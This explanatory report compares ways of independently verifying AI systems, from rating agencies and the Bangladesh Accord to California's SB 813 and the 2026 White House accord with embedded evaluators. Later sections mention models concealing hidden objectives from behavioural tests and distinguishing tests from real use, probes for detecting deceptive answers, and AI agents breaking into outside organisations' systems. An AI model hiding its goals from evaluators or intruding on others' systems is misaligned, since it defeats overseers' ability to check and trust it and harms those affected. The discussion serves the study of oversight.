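Shopping around for ratings can inflate them even when every assessor is honest. Suppose a bank asks three agencies to rate a risky security, each has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly giving it the top grade, and the bank publishes only the most favourable result. If the agencies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real deals often needed two ratings and the agencies' errors were not independent. The inflation grows as the measurements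 become less reliable, which is a reason to worry about AI evaluation.

In May 2010, the Senate voted for a widely supported fix, a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities so that banks could not choose their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study, and the SEC never created the board. Banker & Tradesman judged that the act did little about the conflict of interest. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017, but issuers still pay both agencies for ratings.

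Kalkar and colleagues think AI evaluation is starting out the same way, because frontier developers mostly choose their own evaluators and decide what to publish. They propose that companies pay into a pooled fund that assigns the evaluators.

### A contract in place of a weak state

The garment industry also had a version of issuer-pays, in which factories or their customers hired private auditors to certify working conditions. In August 2012, one auditor certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in that building too, but they hadn't checked whether it was structurally sound.

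About three weeks later, brands including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two international trade union federations. It became the International Accord in 2021. The contract let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration, whereas most voluntary codes do not let anyone sue over a broken promise. The unions brought two cases in 2016. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

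Brands and unions had equal votes on the committee that ran the Accord. The Accord's own engineers inspected more than 1,000 factories by the autumn of 2014 and found over 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded columns. They published their findings for each factory. If an owner refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from that factory. The brands also had to make sure the owners could afford the repairs, which removed a common excuse for not making them.

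By the end of the Accord's first contract in 2018, factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has struck the factories it covered. The Accord's record is clearer than INPO's or the PCAOB's because hazards such as locked doors are easy to recognise and their repair is easy to verify.

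The brands pay fees, with large buyers contributing more than small ones. A brand that stops paying mid-contract is in breach, but it can decline to sign the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues consider it a weakness that the system depends on brands choosing to sign. Walmart and Gap objected to the legal liability and never signed the original contract. They joined a rival scheme that unions had no power to enforce.

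The Accord operated with little help from the Bangladeshi state because the brands' orders gave it leverage over the factories. But the government and the factory owners came to resent a foreign inspectorate. After a long court case, the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new local council in 2020. The owners, who had no vote under the Accord, received a third of the seats on the council.

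### Meta's trust and the limits of its independence

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to hear appeals from people who thought the company had wrongly removed a post or left one up. The company had faced years of criticism over hate speech, including in Myanmar, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that one company should not make so many decisions about speech alone. The board began accepting cases in October 2020.

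Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust employs the board's members, and Meta cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome decision without the trustees' agreement. Kalkar and colleagues see the board's dependence on periodic top-ups from Meta as the limit of this arrangement. Meta can stop giving, and everyone at the board knows roughly when the money would run out.

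The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and most of its published decisions have overturned the company's. But the board decides few cases. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the board had decided 20 cases. It hoped to have a wider effect through policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but does not have to follow. By the board's count, Meta has carried out or made progress on most of them.

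The Oversight Board still has no power over Meta's biggest decisions. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. The board complained afterwards that the company had acted hastily, which was roughly all that its charter, written by Meta, allowed it to do. No regulator backed the board, and no other company shared the cost or the consequences.

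An AI developer could copy this design within a year or two. It might work for appeals from users whose requests a chatbot refused or whose accounts the company closed. It would be a much weaker check on the release of a dangerous model, because the developer would decide in advance which questions its overseer could answer.

### Applying these designs to AI

A review of the academic literature, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), finds that researchers working on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power and other established industries. Some conditions are favourable. There are only a handful of frontier developers, fewer than INPO's members, so their chief executives could easily meet and compare grades. Trout thinks a severe accident would damage all of them, perhaps enough to cause another "AI winter", a long period of low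 investment. He sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

The main difficulty is that AI developers compete for the same customers, as auditors do, so one developer's scandal may send users to another. The stock market reached record highs after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that investors did not think the whole industry's future was at risk. A much worse accident could change their minds, but waiting for one would be a poor plan because an AI catastrophe might kill far more people than Three Mile Island did.

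Trout would therefore have the government create a shared interest in advance by requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual that they owned together, as the utilities own theirs. The mutual could inspect its members, fund safety research and charge careless companies more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for his research. One advantage of his proposal is that a developer could not leave without breaking the law. He acknowledges that the worst accidents would cost more than commercial insurance covers, which is roughly $20 billion in liabilities. The owners would also have to set premiums for events that have never happened.

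That is hard because nobody agrees on how to measure the safety of an AI model. INPO can count emergency shutdowns, and the Accord's engineers could compare a building with a building code. The rating agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults, but their worst failure came in rating mortgage securities with a short history. An AI evaluator's position is closer to rating those securities. A mutual could still begin with things that are easy to check, such as whether a developer protects its model weights and reports incidents.

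Self-inspection would make the problem worse. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Several technical safeguards produce a certificate or signed record that means little unless an independent body vouches for it. Self-regulation works best for monitoring a model's written reasoning, which a company can do on its own servers. The study's definition of self-regulation excludes industry groups that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so its result is not an argument against an INPO for AI.

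Speed is the other obstacle. INPO visits a plant about every two years, and the PCAOB published its results for 2025 in August 2026. A reactor changes little between visits, but a frontier developer may release several new models in that time. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to a particular version and use of a system, and requiring a new assessment when either changes. This is sound, but it would multiply the work for a profession that hardly exists yet.

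In nuclear power, INPO monitors operating data from every plant between its visits, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors permanently at each site. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to host evaluators inside their companies, which should help outsiders keep up with new models. But the NRC, not the plant's owner, chooses and pays the nuclear inspectors.

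## Licensed private verifiers and California's SB 813

A government can also decide what inspections must achieve and leave the inspecting to private companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. They first published the idea in December 2019. In September 2026, California enacted Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which adopts part of the idea but does not make inspection compulsory.

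### How a regulatory market would work

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) identify two faults in the usual ways of governing AI. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies can write the requirements, but then unelected people decide questions such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

Under their proposal, the government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system lets through, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. The government then licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve the outcome. Every company in the field has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. Finally, the government audits the regulators' results. In *Regulatory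 Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, regulators can be commercial or non-profit, and each field should have several.

If criminals found a new way to fool banks' AI systems, an agency would have to draft a rule, take comments and perhaps defend the rule in court. In a regulatory market, the required outcome stays the same, so neither the legislature nor the agency has to act. The private regulator rewrites its tests, and its clients have to accept them. It might already have software that automatically samples each bank's transactions, one of Hadfield and Clark's examples. The private regulator can also pay engineers market salaries and sell the same service in several countries, as long as each one licenses it.

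Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better oversight methods, which they think the public sector is unlikely to develop. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their work, adds that AI agents could let a small team of overseers do much more.

Licensing private regulators would save time mostly in revising rules. The legislature still has to pass the original law, and officials have to define outcomes and license regulators before any inspection can begin.

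### Where a race to leniency could start

The weak point is that companies choose their own regulator. In the 2020 version of the proposal, the government sets how well private regulators must achieve public goals, and the regulators compete on other things, such as price and convenience. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator falls short. If it can't, a regulator can save money by checking less, and companies that want an easy inspection will move to it. Stricter regulators then lose clients and have to relax too. Inspections become more lenient until the government would notice and punish any further loosening.

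Suppose a private regulator gains *G* in profit from leniency, has a licence worth *V*, and loses the licence with probability *p* if it is lenient. Leniency is profitable if *G* is greater than *p* × *V*. If *G* is $2 million and *V* is $40 million, the government has to catch more than 5 per cent of lenient regulators to make leniency unprofitable. That should be feasible for bank fraud, because victims complain and the losses appear in the accounts. Catching lenient regulators is much harder when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators would have the same record until the disaster.

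The government might also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence, which is its main sanction. If only three regulators held licences, revoking one would leave many companies without the oversight the law requires, and the other two might not have the staff to take on those companies.

Regulatory markets therefore suit frequent, measurable harms better than rare, extreme ones. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not work in every circumstance. Clark's employer would be one of the companies buying the oversight, so he has a personal stake in how strict it is.

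### SB 813 in 2025

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Fathom, a non-profit that advocates independent verification of AI, was the bill's sponsor, California's term for an outside group that promotes a bill. Under the bill, the state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications.

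Certification was voluntary, but developers had a strong incentive to seek it. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, neither its developer nor a company using it would be liable unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

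The staff also predicted a race to the bottom, because certifiers would compete for clients and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. They doubted that the attorney general had the capacity to monitor certifiers. The bill did not let him change an applicant's plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence from the industry.

Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and named itself as one. A coalition of technology and children's groups was not sure that anyone else in the country could meet the requirements. So Fathom was promoting a law that could give it a licence and, through the liability shield, customers. Kalkar and colleagues cite Fathom's polling as showing that 67 per cent of Americans view independent verification organisations (IVOs) favourably. Fathom's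 interest in the law is a reason to be cautious about that polling, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill. The Chamber found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and wanted industry to have a role in the new bodies. The lawyers said that courts could already consider a good private standard, and that a bad one should not prevent victims from suing. McNerney agreed to weaken the liability shield to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to none.

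### From a state commission to a voluntary list

By January 2026, the bill gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission, and the certifiers had become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission that would also compare existing standards, advise state agencies and keep a public register. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that the bill also no longer included the presumption of due care.

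TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, now objected that the bill lacked clear incentives. Companies did have little reason to pay for a certificate that offered no legal protection, but legal protection had been the part of the bill that consumer groups most disliked. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again. The commission would have seven members and publish minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for identifying systems that went well beyond it. According to another staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's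 normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review.

That question applies to regulatory markets generally. Experts can write standards quickly partly because they can skip these procedures. But if companies have to follow the standards in practice, they can fairly ask for the same protections they would have against an agency's rules.

Before the final vote, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standards. The Senate accepted the changes by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

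Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must by 1 January 2028 publish application requirements and selection criteria for IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has suitable experts, can assess an AI system's risks, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence, but it may redact trade secrets.

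The statute does not require any company to hire an IVO, and it sets no safety standard for AI systems. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This prevents an IVO from selling a favourable verdict outright, but the company still chooses and pays its assessor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already treat audits in much the same way.

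The law therefore has the licences of a regulatory market and some supervision of the licensees, but no required outcomes and no compulsory purchase.

SB 813 was not especially fast either. The bill took more than 18 months to pass, and the agency then has almost 16 more, until January 2028, to set the rules for choosing IVOs. That makes about 34 months from introduction to deadline, only five months less than the EU took from proposing the AI Act to bringing it into force. If AI capability doubles every seven months, it will double almost five times in those 34 months, and if it doubles every four months, more than eight times. The first IVOs could be designated later than January 2028, because the deadline applies only to the rules. An IVO's first annual report is due at least 12 months after its designation, so if the agency uses all its time, no reports will be due before 2029.

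### The case for starting with a voluntary law

SB 813 has a reasonable defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four earlier California bills that at some point required independent audits of AI systems and then lost the requirement. One was SB 53, the 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. As of July 2026, California had not enacted such a requirement. Business groups opposed one of the audit bills, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and noting that the auditors had no established standards or professional rules.

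Legislators are reluctant to require audits when there are few qualified auditors, but without that requirement, people are reluctant to set up audit firms. A state list of approved verifiers could help increase the supply of auditors. CIO Dive quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who expects the framework to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI also called the California laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement.

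This argument is weakened by the fact that listing verifiers does not create demand for their assessments. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Some firms may want an assessment to reassure business customers or insurers, but the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to ask for one.

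### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, as reported in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

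Illinois did the reverse of California by requiring audits without having a public body license the auditors. Its law, SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit and has to report any serious departure from the law, including its rationale. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, while the public gets a summary. Auditors only have to be competent and financially independent of frontier developers.

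Illinois requires developers to buy audits but does not vet the auditors, while California will vet auditors and leave developers free not to use them. A developer could hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit, although neither law requires this and the first Illinois audits may come before California has designated any IVOs.

The Illinois audit is also narrow, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. A developer that carefully follows a weak framework could do well.

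Connecticut's pilot, enacted in May 2026, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model because the state sets the risk standards that up to five approved IVOs will apply. Taking part is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

The table compares the main measures, mostly following Kalkar and colleagues, whose survey covers the position in October 2026.

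| Measure | Status | Must companies be assessed? | Who approves the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | No | Auditors register with the same agency |
| Connecticut pilot | Law since May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
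| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | Nobody |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

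The two federal proposals would combine licensing with mandatory assessment. Neither had become law by October, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Each has supporters in both parties, which improves its chances in the next Congress.

The Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small verifier might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But this protection would also cover careless verifiers, and the threat of being sued is one of the few things that could counteract their incentive to be lenient. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so a weak federal scheme could replace a stronger state one.

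### A fund that chooses the verifier

The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026 is part of a larger design. Payment would be compulsory, and several new bodies would share the work. Uma Kalkar and co-author Rumman Chowdhury both belong to Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems.

A designating body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and what each may evaluate. Approval to assess AI classroom tutors, for instance, would not cover cyberattack tests. The body would later check a sample of each IVO's work, including some randomly chosen evaluations, and could withdraw its approval. It would not carry out evaluations itself.

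A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the verifiers and pay them. It would be part of the designating body but governed separately, and neither companies nor verifiers could help run it. A company could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or a long list of faults. It would also set aside money for repeating doubtful evaluations, and companies could not veto that work.

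An arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes over what information a company has to hand over. A panel of other IVOs would hear disputes about the findings. A verifier that still could not get the evidence it needed could report that the evidence was insufficient. This is sensible because otherwise a company might do better by hiding a damaging document than by disclosing it.

Access to the findings would be tiered. The assessed company and the designating body would receive the whole report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. If a product combined two companies' technology, each company would see the findings about its own part but not the other's secrets. Standards bodies would get anonymous data from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of each evaluation's result, scope and limitations.

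Setting up this system would take time, because most of these bodies do not exist and, as Kalkar and colleagues accept, a compulsory fund would need legislation. Taking away the company's choice of verifier would also make the regulatory market work much less like a market. IVOs would still compete for assignments on quality, but the result would look quite like the American system for new medicines, in which drug companies pay fees and a public agency reviews the evidence. That resemblance may be a strength, but it weakens the claim that private verification is a faster alternative to government regulation.

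The four co-authors also have a stake in the design. All belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two run a project on testing AI in everyday use, a kind of work they want the system to support more. The fund would pay for evaluations, training and new methods, which would expand their field. They worry that the current pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and shares that staff's outlook on risk. That may be true, but those evaluators could also compete with the co-authors for the fund's money.

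Despite their interest, their criticism that the current bills concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more common harms is worth considering. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Schools and employers that use AI need evidence about much smaller problems. But people can often sue over ordinary harms, and verifiers are scarce, so it would be reasonable to use the first few on harms that no court could remedy.

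### One evaluation, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues mention an AI tutor built on a frontier developer's model. To see how their system would work, suppose a company sells such a tutor to schools, and the law requires an evaluation because children use it. The numbers below are invented.

The fund administrator invites bids from IVOs approved for education. Each bidder submits a plan that specifies the tutor version, the pupils who use it, the question to answer and the evidence required. In the winning plan, the question is whether the tutor gives pupils aged 11 to 14 dangerous advice in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Choosing the IVO takes two weeks.

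The IVO asks the tutor company for its complaint records and the frontier developer for its safety tests. The developer offers only a summary because the tests contain trade secrets. After two weeks, the arbitrator rules that the IVO may read the full tests in a secure room but may not copy them.

Over the next six weeks, the IVO runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous advice. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the IVO can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if pupils have two million conversations with the tutor each month, a rate just below the limit would still mean almost 2,000 dangerous answers a month. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which they may not, because children often ask things that adults did not expect.

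The IVO also finds that the tutor company kept no record of complaints from pupils with disabilities, so it reports insufficient evidence on that point. The company has four weeks to reply and correct what it can, and the IVO checks the corrections. The tutor company then gets the full report, the developer gets the findings about its model, and schools and parents can read the public statement. The schools and any regulator with authority over them, not the IVO, decide whether the tutor stays in use.

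The whole process has taken 14 weeks. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so the frontier developer may have replaced its model before the statement appears. If the tutor company switches to the new model, the IVO will have to reassess the tutor. The reassessment should be quicker because the IVO could reuse its plan and test questions. The system would still work much better if companies warned verifiers before an update.

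### What tests cannot verify

The tutor is comparatively easy to verify because dangerous advice is visible in its answers. Some of the most important safety claims about frontier models concern things that may not be visible. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during a test produces the same test results as a model without one.

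Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always behave well under test, a clean result leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the tests would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers it to about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.95). So behavioural tests are useful when concealment is imperfect. But nobody knows how often a capable model would succeed in concealing an objective, and the figure could rise with each new model. Some models can already distinguish tests from real use.

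Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient for showing that a model has a particular ability or for measuring bias, but they object to laws and codes that treat it as proof that something is absent. They examined 21 governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary frameworks, and discuss seven in detail. In each of the seven, they found claims that outside verifiers could not check with their usual access. Singapore's testing framework came closest to matching its claims to what verifiers can check, because many of those claims can be broken down into things a test can measure.

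They also want verifiers to look inside models. One method is to train a simple detector, called a linear probe, on the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in practice. If 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 answers would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 999 honest ones. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, so verifiers would need other evidence before accusing a developer.

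Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside verifiers rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Both work at Lexsi Labs, which researches such methods, so they have some interest in the remedy, but the logical point about concealment does not depend on it.

The objection applies more strongly to some of the American measures than to others. An Illinois auditor can check whether a developer carried out the tests it promised and gave a senior employee responsibility for safety, since both leave records. The FRONTIER AI Act would require much more of IVOs, which would have to verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. SB 813 postpones the problem by letting IVOs propose their own methods, which the state agency will then have to judge. It would be a mistake for the agency to approve an applicant because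 its tests are widely used, since the whole profession's tests could miss the same risks.

Verifiers can already find dangerous abilities, poor security and broken promises, and finding any of these is worth the cost of verification, so the limits of current methods are not a good reason to wait for perfect ones. But a report that finds no problems should state which claims the evidence supports and which nobody can yet check. Otherwise, a licensed verifier could make the public more confident in a model than the verifier's tests justify, and a court might give the developer credit for the report.

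## The White House Accord and self-policing by AI companies

California may not approve its first independent verifiers until 2028. The largest American AI companies promised to hire outside auditors much sooner, in a one-page accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Concern had grown over the summer because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Trump dismissed these worries and preferred to let the companies police themselves.

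### Four commitments on one page

Trump calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Amodei of Anthropic. Nvidia is an odd member because it mainly sells chips to the others. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

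Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure any problems are fixed.

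The board committee could turn out to be the most useful part of the accord. If a company's safety team finds that its monitoring often fails, executives may ignore the warning because they want to release a model on time. Under the accord, the team also reports to directors who are supposed to be independent of those executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

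The companies can decide most of the details themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass, as it could under the Illinois law. The auditors report to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish their findings. It also does not have to stop training a model or delay a release if they find something serious.

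The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But Basu thinks David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as if the work were finished.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense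 Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

Trump told the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force has 120 days to report to him on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force first met on 15 October. If the 120 days run from then, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

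At that meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks leads a study of AI risks, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying out the accord. The Department of Labor will receive reports on how AI affects workers and the economy, so the Force deals mainly with safety and security.

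The Force has no disclosed budget and no power of its own to write rules or fine companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released at the launch gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton later said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force's charter leaves the industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks and calls for recommendations that the government can carry out under existing law, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

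The charter could still lead to a legal duty for AI companies, because the Force will reportedly consider whether the law should require them to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. But House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubt that a task force without backing from Congress can achieve much. The Force's work may not end in February, because Trump could extend it beyond 120 days or hand the Force's functions to an agency.

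The accord set no dates, but the government and the companies agreed some on 3 December, when the task force met representatives of the five other signatories and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

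If the companies keep to these dates, all four commitments will be in operation about four months after the signing. But the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company may also have different standards, because the White House described them as internal. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The Force's report to Trump could record which companies were late, because it is due about two weeks after the January deadline.

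### Outside researchers inside the companies

Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious promise about outside checks. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to bring "embedded evaluators" into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Ordinary evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release, but embedded ones can also follow its training, talk to staff and examine the decisions behind it.

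Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted information.

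According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or end their stay.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

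| Evaluator | Company | Agreed work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and checking that they behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |
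| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential details removed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public |

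Thezvi approves of OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. This is plausible because the accord does not specify how much access an auditor should have, so a company can comply with it and still break a stronger promise like Altman's.

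Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for instance, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an embarrassing fact could stay secret if it left no records and OpenAI would not confirm it.

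### Who controls publication, and who pays

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become easier by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not fit all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

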